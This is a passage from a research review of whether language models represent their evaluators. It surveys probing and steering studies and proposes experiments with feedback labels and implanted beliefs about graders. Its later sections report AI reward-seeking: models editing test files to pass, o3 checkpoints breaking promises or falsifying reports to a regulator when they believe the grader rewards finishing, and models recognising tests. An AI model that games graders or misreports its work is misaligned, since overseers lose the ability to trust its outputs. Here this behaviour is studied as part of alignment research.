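They tested whether the axis separated tokens after the successful move from tokens before it on 25 new criteria. In the best layers, the AUROC was above 0.95, which means that a random token from after the move scored higher than a random token from before it more than 95% of the time. This figure could partly reflect position, since tokens after the move also come later in the paragraph.

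The results on other tasks are harder to explain that way. Jiang and colleagues had Qwen3-8B attempt 455 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, and then asked it whether its answer was correct. Activations along the axis were higher for "yes" than for "no", and the pattern reversed when the researchers asked whether the answer was incorrect. Activations also fell just before the model changed course with a phrase like "Wait". In programming, activations were usually higher for correct code than for corrupted versions of it.

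The researchers then steered the model by adding a multiple of the axis to its activations:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha \hat{v},$$

where $\hat{v}$ is the axis scaled to length 1 and α sets the strength and sign. Steering towards high value made the model more likely to predict that a partial solution would succeed, and less likely to backtrack. It also wrote shorter code with fewer comments. Steering towards low value had the opposite effects.

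#### What preference training changed

Jiang and colleagues also trained 50 copies of the model with DPO, each to choose a particular word from a list. The preferred word had the highest activation along the axis in 21% of trials before training, which is close to chance, and in 36.2% afterwards. The effect extended to code, where models asked to use their preferred word in variable names wrote fewer comments.

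So training on preferences can change a model's internal representation of value. But the trained models chose the preferred word 88% of the time, far more often than the axis ranked it first. If the axis represented what the training rewarded, we would expect the two rates to be closer.

#### Confidence, not a rater's opinion

Jiang and colleagues interpret the axis as the model's confidence that its current course will succeed. Part of their evidence is that the word's position matters. In ten of the trained models, the share of trials in which the preferred word ranked first rose from 24.1% to 35.9% when the word appeared in the model's own response, but only from 19.3% to 20.2% when it appeared in the user's list. An axis that represented "the rater would like this word" should respond in both places.

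Jiang and colleagues built a second direction, the boundary axis, by comparing the whole paragraph after the discovery with the paragraph in which it happened. After DPO, the preferred word ranked first on this axis more often in both positions. Steering the preferred word along the boundary axis in the user's list also raised the original model's chance of choosing that word from 37.7% to 44.1%, but steering along the value axis didn't. They suggest that the boundary axis represents how good something is, in the sense of how likely it is to earn the user's approval.

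The boundary axis is therefore the better candidate for an evaluator representation, but it might still represent approval in general. The 50 criteria work like 50 raters with different tastes, and averaging over them removes most of what is specific to any one rater. To find out whether a network represents a particular evaluator, a researcher needs a direction that stops working when the evaluator changes.

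Most of the study used one small model. The two axes also show that a slight change in how an axis is constructed can change its effects. Jiang and colleagues also tested a larger model that other researchers had trained to treat a fictional company's prompts as evaluations. The model's value was higher on those prompts than on deployment prompts, while the original model showed no such difference. The trained model may have associated evaluation with reward, or the evaluation tasks may have had clearer criteria for success.

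### Traces of reward and feedback

In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) looked for individual neurons that predict whether a model will solve a problem. They trained a probe on activations from throughout the model's answers. When they tested it on activations from just before an answer began, less than 1% of the neurons were enough for the prediction. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, they then set the most important 1% of neurons to zero in one layer at a time. Accuracy on MATH500 fell from 75.2% to an average of 20.3% over four layers, but was 74.6% when they chose the neurons at random. Factual recall hardly changed in the one layer where they tested it.

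These neurons seem to matter for reasoning, though Xu and colleagues warn that they may partly overlap with neurons that have unusually large activations. The reward depended on whether the answer was correct, so the result concerns expected success, not anyone's opinion of the text. Removing a representation of the evaluator should instead make the model stop catering to the evaluator's mistakes while leaving it able to solve problems.

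In *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2023) studied feedback more directly. They used DPO to train models with 70 million to 2 billion parameters, rewarding helpful and harmless answers in one set and toxic answers in another. Probes then classified text as likely to receive positive or negative feedback with at least 99.8% accuracy in every model.

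That result is weaker evidence of evaluator representations than it sounds, because the test texts were deliberate rewrites that differed in how harmful they were. The two evaluators had opposite preferences, so a probe that could tell toxic text from harmless text would do equally well on both sets of models with the labels swapped, and the results were almost identical. To show that feedback had taught the models anything, the researchers would have needed to train the same probes on the models before DPO.

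The researchers tested finer distinctions with models trained by PPO to write positive text. The reward came from a sentiment dictionary that scores each word from −4 to +4. The probes usually predicted the correct sign, but the rank correlation between their estimates and the dictionary's scores was at most 0.093, where 1 is perfect agreement. For "precious", which the dictionary scores at 2.7, one probe estimated −0.81. When the researchers removed features that GPT-4 had identified as related to the task, average reward fell from 1.95 to 1.69 in one model and from 2.07 to 1.96 in another, but did not fall in a third. The networks evidently contained information about sentiment, but the study provides little evidence that they represented this dictionary's particular scores.

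### Several criteria, one control

A network may represent different criteria separately without using them separately. *Inside the Scorer* (Huang, Wang and Hsieh, 2026) tested this in 25 open models prompted to grade essays. The models had 0.13 to 10.31 billion parameters and no instruction tuning. The essays were 75 responses from an English test for Taiwanese students, in three parts of increasing length, and human raters had given each an overall score.

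Linear probes could predict the human scores from the models' activations. In the longest part, the probe on the best layer beat a test with shuffled scores in all 25 models, but in the shortest part it did so in only nine. The models' own scores agreed modestly with the human ones, with a median correlation of 0.41. The models contained information about quality that their own scores didn't fully reflect.

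The researchers found a direction for each criterion by averaging the difference in activations between 26 highly rated responses and versions that Llama 3.3 70B had made worse in a single respect, such as grammar, vocabulary or cohesion. Two trained raters identified the intended flaw in all 104 altered versions. In the two longer parts, the directions for different criteria were clearly distinct, though some overlapped.

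Huang and colleagues then steered the models as they graded the altered essays. Adding the grammar direction raised the grade of an essay with bad grammar, but adding the vocabulary direction raised it almost as much. Across all comparisons, the matching direction raised grades by 0.0074 points more than a mismatched one, or about 2% of the effect. Even for the quarter of directions they had measured most reliably, the advantage was at most 8.3% of the effect.

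Overlap between the directions doesn't explain this. When the researchers removed the part that two directions had in common, what remained of the matching direction raised the grade by 0.194 points more than a random direction did, and what remained of the mismatched direction raised it by 0.181 points more. The models seem to have one general mechanism for controlling the grade, which several criteria can affect.

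People who grade essays show a similar *halo effect*, in which an overall impression influences their scores on separate criteria. The models might have learned this from people, but Huang and colleagues couldn't check because the essays had no human scores for individual criteria. These models were also acting as evaluators rather than learning from one. Still, a study of two evaluators could easily have the same problem. Probes might find a separate direction for each evaluator's approval, but steering along either could just make the text more polished, which both evaluators like.

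### Who grades, and what they reward

Some researchers have looked for representations of a grader in models trained by reinforcement learning. Højmark and colleagues list three kinds of evidence for reward-seeking, one of which is reasoning that appears only in a model's activations. *Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment*, an early research update, describes a steering experiment on Qwen3.6-27B. The researchers wrote 270 pairs of prompts, telling the model in one version that a script would check the answer and in the other that a person would evaluate it. They used the average difference in activations between the two versions as a steering direction.

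Steering towards the script made the model more willing to cause a man's death in a fictional scenario and less accurate on questions about common misconceptions. Steering towards the person had the opposite effects. The researchers suggest that steering along this direction moves the model between personas.

A reader pointed out in a comment that the prompts varied two things at once, because the script checked for a correct answer while the person judged overall quality. The reader separated these and steered with each in turn:

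| Direction | Harmful choice, steering at −0.1 and +0.1 (%) | Harmful choice, steering at −0.3 and +0.3 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 54 and 88 | 14 and 84 |
| Machine or human grader | 72 and 72 | 32 and 74 |
| Correctness or overall quality | 56 and 78 | 22 and 92 |
| Random | 66 and 72 | 54 and 36 |

With weak steering, changing what the grader rewarded made a difference, but changing who graded the answer did not. With strong steering, both had large effects, but so did a random direction. In a related scenario about leaking information, a random direction lowered the rate from 94% to 48%. Steering can therefore disrupt a model in ways unrelated to the direction's meaning, so any test of an evaluator representation needs random directions of the same strength for comparison, preferably many.

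### Looking inside decision transformers

Decision transformers are label-conditioned, and researchers have traced how some very small ones use their labels. In *Decision Transformer Interpretability*, Joseph Bloom trained a network with one layer and two attention heads (components that move information between tokens) to cross a grid. Reaching the goal earned a positive reward, and hitting a wall or a moving obstacle earned −1. The agent avoided obstacles and went to the goal when given a target return of 0.9, but when the target was −1 it stayed away from the goal and did not avoid obstacles.

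Bloom replaced the output of one component at a time with its average. Without one head, the agent entered the goal from above even when asked for a return of −1. Without the other, it hit obstacles when asked for 0.9. Bloom attributes these failures to the network having learned combinations of a requested return, a feature of its surroundings and an action, such as turning away when the requested return was high and an obstacle was in front.

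This looks more like a set of behaviours for each label than a single estimate of how much reward an action will bring. But Bloom calls the analysis a proof of concept, and chose the training settings to make the network easy to interpret.

In *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of a GridWorld Agent-Simulator (Part 1 of N)*, Bloom examined a three-layer network that had to remember whether it had seen a ball or a key and walk to the matching object. When conditioned on zero return, it walked to the wrong object. In one layout, it turned towards the wrong object 88% of the time when conditioned on zero return, but hesitated when conditioned on a high return. So the network had information about which choice would fail, but didn't immediately use it to succeed. Changing the return also sharply changed what one attention head attended to, though Bloom hadn't yet worked out the mechanism.

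Bloom proposed comparing a decision transformer with a network trained to copy actions without return labels. This could show which parts of the decision transformer exist because of the labels, and the same comparison works for language models.

### An experiment that could settle the question

A decisive test needs evaluators whose mistakes the experimenter knows exactly, and whose verdicts the network can't predict from a single feature. Two simple programs would do. Both approve every correct answer, but they make different mistakes:

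- Evaluator 1 likes citations in formal writing and finds them pretentious in casual writing. It approves wrong answers that are formal with a citation or casual without one.
- Evaluator 2 likes equations in long answers and dislikes them in short ones. It approves wrong answers that are long with an equation or short without one.

If these features are independent and equally common, each evaluator approves half of the wrong answers, and the evaluators disagree about half of them. Knowing whether a wrong answer has a citation doesn't help predict evaluator 1's verdict. No weighted sum of citation and formality can get all four combinations right, so a linear probe can fully succeed only if the network has already combined the two features.

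The experiment would then go as follows:

1. Train the models in the table below from the same starting model and for the same number of tokens, with several runs of each.
2. Use Bayes' rule to check whether the labelled models' text probabilities match their evaluators' verdicts on new wrong answers. If they don't, the models haven't learned the evaluators' mistakes, and a search for a representation of them would be premature.
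3. Give every model new wrong answers, with the same label in front of each wherever a model uses labels. Train one linear probe for evaluator 1's verdicts and another for evaluator 2's, and test them on further questions.
4. Steer along each probe's direction, or remove it from the activations, while the models answer new questions.
5. Check whether the wrong answers now fit each evaluator's taste more or less closely, and whether accuracy and fluency have changed.

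| Model | Training text | Reason to include it |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled 1 and labelled 2 | All answers, with one evaluator's labels | Tests whether a direction depends on the evaluator |
| Both evaluators | All answers, with labels such as "evaluator 1: good" | Tests whether one network keeps the two apart |
| Filtered | Answers that evaluator 1 approved, repeated as needed, without labels | Shows what approved text teaches by itself |
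| Shuffled | All answers, with evaluator 1's labels shuffled among the wrong ones | Keeps the information about correctness but removes the pattern in the mistakes |
| Unlabelled | All answers, without labels | Shows what the network represents anyway |

The last two models are important because a large network may contain combinations such as "formal with a citation" by accident. A probe result is evidence of learning from the labels only if the probe performs better on the labelled models than on these two.

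For step 5, we can measure how far a model's wrong answers follow evaluator 1's taste by

$$B_1 = P(\text{citation} \mid \text{formal, wrong}) - P(\text{citation} \mid \text{casual, wrong}).$$

A perfectly trained model has a B₁ of 1 when asked for evaluator 1's approval, −1 when asked for its disapproval, and 0 without labels. B₂ is the equivalent measure for evaluator 2, based on equations in long and short answers. Removing a representation of evaluator 1's verdict should bring B₁ closer to 0. Removing a direction that only represents citations would have little systematic effect on B₁, because it would make citations more or less common in both kinds of writing.

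The effect of adding the direction is harder to predict. If the direction represents a forecast that the text will win approval, raising it could make the model stop trying to win approval, much as high value stopped Qwen3-8B from checking its work. So the experimenter should accept a change either way, provided it is specific to one evaluator and larger than the changes random directions produce.

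The possible results would mean quite different things:

| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| The models' text probabilities match the verdicts, but probes do no better than in the shuffled and unlabelled models | The network probably uses separate writing patterns, or stores the verdict in a form that linear probes miss |
| Probes do better in the labelled models, but changing the direction has no more effect than a random one | The information is present, but the model may not use it when writing |
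| Either evaluator's direction changes B₁ and B₂ about equally | The direction controls something general, such as confidence or polish |
| Each direction changes only its own evaluator's measure, and accuracy stays the same | The network has a separate representation of each evaluator's verdict |

The clearest test uses the model trained on both evaluators. Removing evaluator 1's direction should lower B₁ when the model is conditioned on evaluator 1's approval, but leave B₂ unchanged when it is conditioned on evaluator 2's.

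A negative result would be more convincing if the same methods worked on models where the answer is known. Researchers could test them on a model trained to write the label after each answer, since its activations at that point must contain the verdict. They could also use the model from the previous section that was deliberately taught to exploit reward-model biases.

Comparing the labelled models with the filtered model would show whether a model needs labels to learn a representation of its evaluator. The filtered model should also reach a B₁ of 1, because every wrong answer in its training text fits evaluator 1's taste. If it had the same kind of representation as the labelled models, training on approved text would be enough to produce one. If only the labelled models had it, that would be the first direct evidence that conditioning on feedback labels teaches a language model to represent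 its evaluator.

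## Behavioural tests for evaluator modelling

Behavioural tests need only the text a model writes and the probabilities it assigns, so researchers can run them without looking inside the network. They can show what a model has learned about its evaluator's mistakes, though not that an internal variable exists. One of them directly checks whether a model's beliefs about an evaluator drive its behaviour.

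### Asking for approval where it differs from quality

In the simplest test, the experimenter asks a label-conditioned model for "good" answers and checks whether they are better answers or only answers that the evaluator likes. To build the disagreement set for this test, the experimenter needs a measure of quality more reliable than the evaluator, such as an answer key. The experimenter also needs to know a weakness of the evaluator. One way to find a weakness is to change a single feature of an answer and collect the verdict again, as Jadhav and colleagues did when they rewrote essays in informal language.

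Answers can be correct or wrong, with or without a citation. If a rater approves every correct answer and also wrong ones with a citation, approval and correctness differ only on wrong answers with a citation. These form the disagreement set, and the other three kinds of answer serve as controls.

Random slips can contaminate the set. If a rater accidentally approves 5% of 1,000 wrong answers that lack citations, 50 of them will look like disagreements even though they reveal no weakness. If each of those 50 were given a second, independent verdict, only two or three would be approved again.

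Changing one feature can also unintentionally change quality. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, wanted pairs of stories that differed in the predictability of their wording but not in quality. When they made a model's word choices more random, the stories became less predictable, but some stopped making sense. In one, a river on a map had not existed for centuries, and a paragraph later someone must have erased it. In four sampled pairs, the less predictable stories scored 2, 3, 4 and 4 out of 5 for coherence, while their partners all scored 5.

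Nik Khah and Bahreini also tried selecting pairs of ordinary stories that happened to differ. The difference shrank from 0.260 to 0.176 nats (units of surprise) per token when they measured it on the half of each story that they hadn't used to select the pairs, so about a third of it came from the selection itself. An experimenter who picks the most extreme disagreements should therefore measure them again on fresh verdicts.

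Once the set is ready, the model answers new questions of the same type after "good", after "bad" and without a label, and the experimenter sorts its answers into the four kinds. Suppose, as before, that half of the training answers are correct and a fifth of the wrong ones have a citation. Suppose also that half of the correct ones have a citation. The results should then depend on what the model has learned:

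| What the model has learned | Correct after "good" (%) | Wrong answers with a citation, after "good" (%) | Wrong answers with a citation, after "bad" (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the labels | 50 | 20 | 20 |
| Correct answers get "good" more often | 83 | 20 | 20 |
| Answers with citations get "good" more often | 58 | 39 | 0 |
| The rater's full rule | 83 | 100 | 0 |

Accuracy rises to 83% whether or not the model has learned the rater's weakness, so only the wrong answers can distinguish the two cases. Real models will probably fall between these rows. Detecting a rise from 20% to 30% would take roughly 290 wrong answers per condition, or about 1,750 answers if one in six is wrong.

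Even when the result is clear, it can be hard to tell what caused the behaviour. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) examines how often models invent citations at different stages of training and with different prompts. Its design can show that a crude measure based on surface features would score the model that invents more citations higher, but not that such a measure caused the model to invent them. For a label-conditioned model, the comparison with shuffled labels from the previous section can help identify the cause.

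The same study warns that a published question set may end up in later models' training data, after which it no longer measures the same thing. Experimenters should therefore keep part of any disagreement set private.

### Comparing computed verdicts with real ones

A model's own answers may include few of the cases that matter. Its implicit evaluator, the verdicts computed from its text probabilities, covers any text, including answers that the model would almost never write. The test has five steps:

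1. Collect new answers from other writers, with the evaluator's real verdicts.
2. For each answer, subtract its log-probability after "bad" from its log-probability after "good".
3. Use some of the answers to correct for length.
4. On the rest, check how well the differences predict the verdicts, both overall and among wrong answers only.
5. Repeat the test on the starting model, before it had any label-conditioned training.

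In step 4, we can measure how often a randomly chosen approved answer scores higher than a randomly chosen rejected one, counting ties as half. A model that has learned only about correctness would get 92% overall but only 50%, or chance, among wrong answers. A model that has learned the rater's full rule would get 100% among wrong answers.

Step 5 is necessary because labels such as "good" already mean something to a pretrained model. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) roughly compares reward models with Google's Gemma language models. For the newer and larger Gemma models, the log-probabilities for "best" minus those for "worst" began to reproduce a scale from love to despair that also appears in the reward models' scores. The evidence of learning from labels is therefore the improvement over the starting model, especially on the disagreement set.

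A poor score is also ambiguous. Krause and colleagues point out that, when there is plenty of data, classifiers built from text probabilities usually do worse than classifiers trained directly to predict labels. An experimenter can train an ordinary classifier on the same labels. If it predicts the rater's mistakes and the implicit evaluator doesn't, the labels contained a learnable pattern, but the language model either didn't learn it or assigned probabilities too noisy to show it.

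We can reduce noise by comparing each answer with a second version that has a citation added at the end. Everything before the citation contributes equally to both computed verdicts, so it cancels in the comparison. This rater approves correct answers with or without a citation. If the model has learned this, adding a citation should make the verdict much more favourable for a wrong answer and leave it unchanged for a correct one. A model that has only learned to associate citations with "good" would give a more favourable verdict to the version with the citation in both cases.

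### Asking the model for a verdict

A third approach is to show the model an answer and ask whether the rater would approve it. The experimenter can compare the probabilities the model gives to "yes" and "no" as the next word, without having the model write a reply.

If a model has one internal variable for the rater's verdict, it might be able to use it both to write and to answer this question. If it has only learned two writing patterns, it has no particular reason to answer well. Comparing these stated verdicts with the computed ones therefore tells us more than either does alone:

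| Computed verdicts show the rater's mistakes | Stated verdicts show them | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The model can use what it learned for both writing and judging, perhaps through a shared variable |
| Yes | No | It has separate writing patterns, or it can't make sense of the question |
| No | Yes | It knows about raters of this kind, perhaps from pretraining, but doesn't use this when writing |
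| No | No | It hasn't learned the mistakes, or both measurements failed |

The computed and stated verdicts could both be accurate and still come from separate sources. Shared errors would be better evidence of a common source, because two unrelated mechanisms would be less likely to misjudge the rater in the same way. For example, both sets of verdicts might treat footnotes as citations when the rater ignores footnotes.

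#### When writing and judging come apart

Nik Khah and Bahreini's main experiment shows why we shouldn't assume that the two kinds of verdict will agree. It tested whether training that makes a model's writing more predictable also makes the model prefer predictable writing. They compared checkpoints of OLMo-2 and Zephyr, two families of open models with 7 billion parameters, from before and after finetuning on example answers and on preferences. Every checkpoint wrote short stories and also judged pairs of stories written by the other family.

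To measure predictability, Nik Khah and Bahreini had another language model read each story and averaged its surprise, the negative log-probability of each token. They then estimated how the probability p of choosing the first story in a pair depended on the differences in surprise and length:

$$p = a + b \times (\text{difference in surprise}) + c \times (\text{difference in log length}).$$

A negative b means the judge prefers predictable stories, and for a twin of the writer, b should become more negative with training.

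Training made the models' stories more predictable but hardly changed their judgements of which story was better. When scored by a base model from the other family, the trained OLMo-2 checkpoints' stories were 7% to 9% less surprising per token than their own base model's stories, and the trained Zephyr checkpoints' stories were 24% to 25% less surprising. In the judging test, b fell from −0.057 before training to −0.069 at the end for OLMo-2 and rose from 0.024 to 0.076 for Zephyr. No judge's preference for the more predictable story grew by as much as one percentage point, although the data can't rule out an increase of about five points for the pairs that differed most.

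These models never saw feedback labels, and they were asked about their own taste rather than a particular rater's. Each pair also contained stories from different stages of training, so a preference for predictable writing is hard to separate from a preference for one stage's stories. Still, the result shows that training can change what a model writes without a matching change in how it judges. So a label-conditioned model's failure to state its rater's mistakes isn't good evidence that its writing is free of them.

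The wording of the question matters too. Before measuring any preferences, the researchers checked whether each judge preferred a story to the same words in random order. Every checkpoint passed when asked which was "better", but when asked which was "more creative", both base models passed and every trained checkpoint failed. One Zephyr checkpoint chose the scrambled words 87% of the time. Some other judges mostly chose whichever story came first, so the researchers showed every pair in both orders and averaged the results. A test of evaluator modelling needs similar checks, starting with cases where the correct verdict is obvious.

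### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A model could know a lot about its evaluator and still not act on that knowledge. To test this, an experimenter can change the model's beliefs about what the evaluator wants and see if the model's behaviour changes to match. Højmark and colleagues do this with synthetic documents, such as articles, memos and papers, which a language model writes as if an invented fact were true. Finetuning a model on thousands of these documents usually leads it to treat the fact as true.

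Most of their experiments use harmless features of Python code, such as building a list with a one-line "comprehension" or with a loop. The procedure for a feature f is:

1. Write documents in which the grader prefers f and another authority, such as users, prefers the opposite. Write a second collection with the two preferences swapped.
2. Finetune one copy of the model on each collection.
3. Give both copies the same tasks and count how often they use f.
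4. Subtract one rate from the other to get the *grader gap*:

$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f).$$

G is the grader, D is the other authority, and the subscripts show what each prefers. If a copy uses comprehensions 80% of the time when the grader likes them and 30% of the time when the other authority does, the gap is 50 percentage points. The researchers often convert the rates to log-odds first, so changes near 0% or 100% still show up.

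Each authority's preference gets about 4,600 documents, or 10 million tokens. They describe what the authorities want but not how AI models respond, because a model could imitate those responses.

#### Why there has to be an opposing authority

If the documents mentioned only a grader that likes comprehensions, a model trained on thousands of them might use more comprehensions just because training had made comprehensions more salient. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) name this as a rival explanation in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the same work.

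Alternatively, the model might infer that users would like comprehensions too. The researchers saw this happen in early experiments. They had trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents about a fictional EU law that required comprehensions. The model reasoned that the leadership would want to comply with the law, so it used comprehensions.

A simple model shows how the opposing authority helps. Let s_G be 1 if the grader prefers f and −1 if it prefers the opposite, and define s_D in the same way for the other authority. Suppose that

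$$\text{log-odds of using } f = b + g\,s_G + d\,s_D,$$

where b is the model's starting tendency, and g and d are the effects of reading about each authority's preference. The log-odds are b + g − d in the first copy and b − g + d in the second, so the gap is 2(g − d). If reading about anyone's preference for comprehensions makes them more salient, this adds the same amount to g and d, and cancels. The documents also state that the other authority wants the opposite of what the grader wants, so a shift towards the grader can't be an attempt to serve that authority.

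The gap is only a relative measure, so it would be zero for a model that ignored both authorities and for one that followed them equally. The cancellation also requires the two sets of documents to be equally memorable and convincing. The researchers matched the documents' length, number and tone, but acknowledge that other differences could remain.

#### Models with known preferences

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each version favoured the authority it was trained to please. When the documents set the grader against users, for example, the version trained to please the grader had a gap of 81 points.

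The version trained to please users was less consistent, and on three other coding tests it sided slightly with the grader on average. The researchers attribute this to weak training, since the original model already leaned towards the grader. That is plausible, but the original lean also makes the absolute size of a gap harder to trust than a change in the gap between two versions of a model.

They then tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained with reinforcement learning on coding tasks that rewarded cheating. Both had learned to pass by editing the test files. Averaged over three opposing authorities, the grader gap for comprehensions was 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 points in the version that cheated. In Kimi K2.5, another open model, it rose from 2 to 15 points. The documents never mentioned the tricks these models had learned, so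 a narrow habit of editing test files wouldn't explain the increase.

#### The o3 training run

The main experiment used four checkpoints from the o3 reinforcement learning run that produced the promise-breaking result in the first section. The researchers tested three features of coding style and every pairing of four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. This required 36 finetuned copies of each checkpoint.

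Averaged over 14 coding tests, the grader gap against all three opponents grew between the earliest and latest checkpoints, and the estimated probability of an increase rounded to 1.000 each time. Gaps between the other authorities changed much less. On a test involving ethical dilemmas, however, the probability that the grader had gained on users was only 0.17.

Later checkpoints also mentioned the documents' content more often in their written reasoning, and this alone might explain why they sided with the grader more. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis using only responses that recalled the preferences correctly. The probability that the gap had grown was still at least 0.997, but excluding the other responses left at most 1.1% of the earliest checkpoint's responses on ten of the tests.

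On the four tests where the researchers counted such mentions by authority, the reasoning was almost always about the grader, even though the checkpoints could usually name both authorities' preferences when asked. Part of the gap may therefore reflect which authority's preferences the checkpoints considered, rather than a deliberate choice between the two.

In the promise-breaking experiment, the documents describe a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who demand honesty, or the reverse. The earliest checkpoint broke its promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing and 24% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. The latest checkpoint's rates were 87% and 9%. Believing that the grader rewarded finishing rather than honesty therefore multiplied the odds of breaking the promise by about 2 in the earliest checkpoint and 68 in the latest.

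The latest checkpoint already broke the promise about 87% of the time before reading any documents. Compared with that baseline, the documents about a grader that rewards honesty made it much more honest, and the documents about a grader that rewards finishing didn't make it less honest. The checkpoints differed in the same way in a second test, where the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator.

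These results are strong evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model's behaviour depend more on its beliefs about a grader. But the trend over training comes from a single run, and most of the tasks were short. The researchers also supplied the beliefs, so the experiments don't show that o3 had learned what its real graders reward. The belief test shows whether a model would act on what it knows about its evaluator, while the disagreement set and the computed verdicts show whether it has learned the evaluator's actual mistakes.

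### Suspicion, instructions and shallow beliefs

Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would take far fewer resources than finetuning on documents. When Højmark and colleagues tried it, the gap did not grow between the earliest and latest o3 checkpoints, and in many comparisons it shrank. One reason may be that models can recognise such a prompt as a test. GPT-5.5, for example, treated a stated conflict between the grader and users as a test and wrote its code in the users' preferred style. The rise in metagaming over the training run also made it harder to tell why a model chose a particular answer.

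The models also often ignored the stated preferences unless the prompt told them to think about those preferences. The latest checkpoint was worse at following instructions in general, so its gap could have been smaller for reasons unrelated to graders.

Finetuning removes the stated conflict from the prompt, but a model could still suspect that the documents were fake. The researchers used language models to scan about 80,000 responses for such doubts and checked the most suspicious responses by hand. They found one in which a model considered that the information might be a red herring. The scan could catch only doubts that the models wrote down. The researchers are also unsure whether the method will work on more capable models.

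A model can also endorse an implanted belief without using it as expected. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) finetuned Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as an acceptable way to help developers find flaws. The model defended this view when questioned and even in debates. They then used reinforcement learning to teach it to cheat on coding problems, hoping that it wouldn't start misbehaving in other ways because it would treat cheating as acceptable. Instead, models finetuned on the documents became more misaligned (scores of 0.37 to 0.55 across runs) than models that learned to cheat without them (0.25 to 0.36).

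Documents that linked reward hacking to particular ethical views did work as intended. Jose and Stastny conclude that this kind of finetuning is better at creating new associations than at overriding old ones. They measured how a belief affected later training, while Højmark and colleagues measured behaviour immediately, so the failure doesn't directly undermine the o3 results. But it is a reason to test beliefs about features the model doesn't already associate with its evaluator.

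### The belief test with feedback labels

No published study appears to have run the belief test on a label-conditioned model. An experimenter could start with a feature that the model's evaluator ignored, such as whether an answer puts its summary at the beginning or the end. One copy of the model would read documents in which the evaluator likes summaries at the beginning and users like them at the end, and the other copy would read the reverse. Both would then answer questions after "good", after "bad" and without a label. The gaps should differ according to how the model uses its labels:

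| Explanation | Gap after "good" | Gap after "bad" | Gap without a label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each label has its own writing pattern | About zero | About zero | About zero |
| The label makes the model draw on its beliefs about the evaluator | Positive | Negative | About zero |
| The model tries to please the evaluator whatever the label | Positive | Positive | Positive |

A label that is an ordinary word, such as "good", could also act as an instruction. Even a model that had never seen a feedback label might treat it as a request for good writing and follow whatever the documents said about good writing. Running the same test on the starting model would show whether this happens. Using meaningless tokens as labels would largely avoid the problem, especially if the experimenter swapped which token meant approval in half of the training runs.

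Meaningless tokens create a different difficulty. The model may have seen them only in front of training text, never in a sentence about raters, so it could learn from the documents what the raters like without connecting this to the token. The documents could explain that raters put the token on answers they approve of. But they shouldn't include labelled examples of answers with the feature, because those would be more label-conditioned training, and the model could produce the gap just by learning a new writing pattern.

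A label may also lose its effect in an unfamiliar setting. A token that always came before sentences from web pages might do little before a question in a chat, and finetuning on unlabelled documents could weaken it further. The gaps would then be close to zero, whatever the model had learned about its evaluator. The experimenter should therefore check, after the finetuning and in the format of the test, that the label still changes something it was known to change, such as accuracy or toxicity. Højmark and colleagues did a similar check on the models trained to cheat, and found that they still cheated more than the originals after finetuning on the documents.

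Even then, a gap of zero could mean that the documents were badly written. Højmark and colleagues had to revise theirs extensively to get reliable results. Training a second model by reinforcement learning, from the same starting point and with the same evaluator, would help to test this explanation. If the same documents changed that model's behaviour but not the label-conditioned model's, poor documents would be a much less likely explanation.
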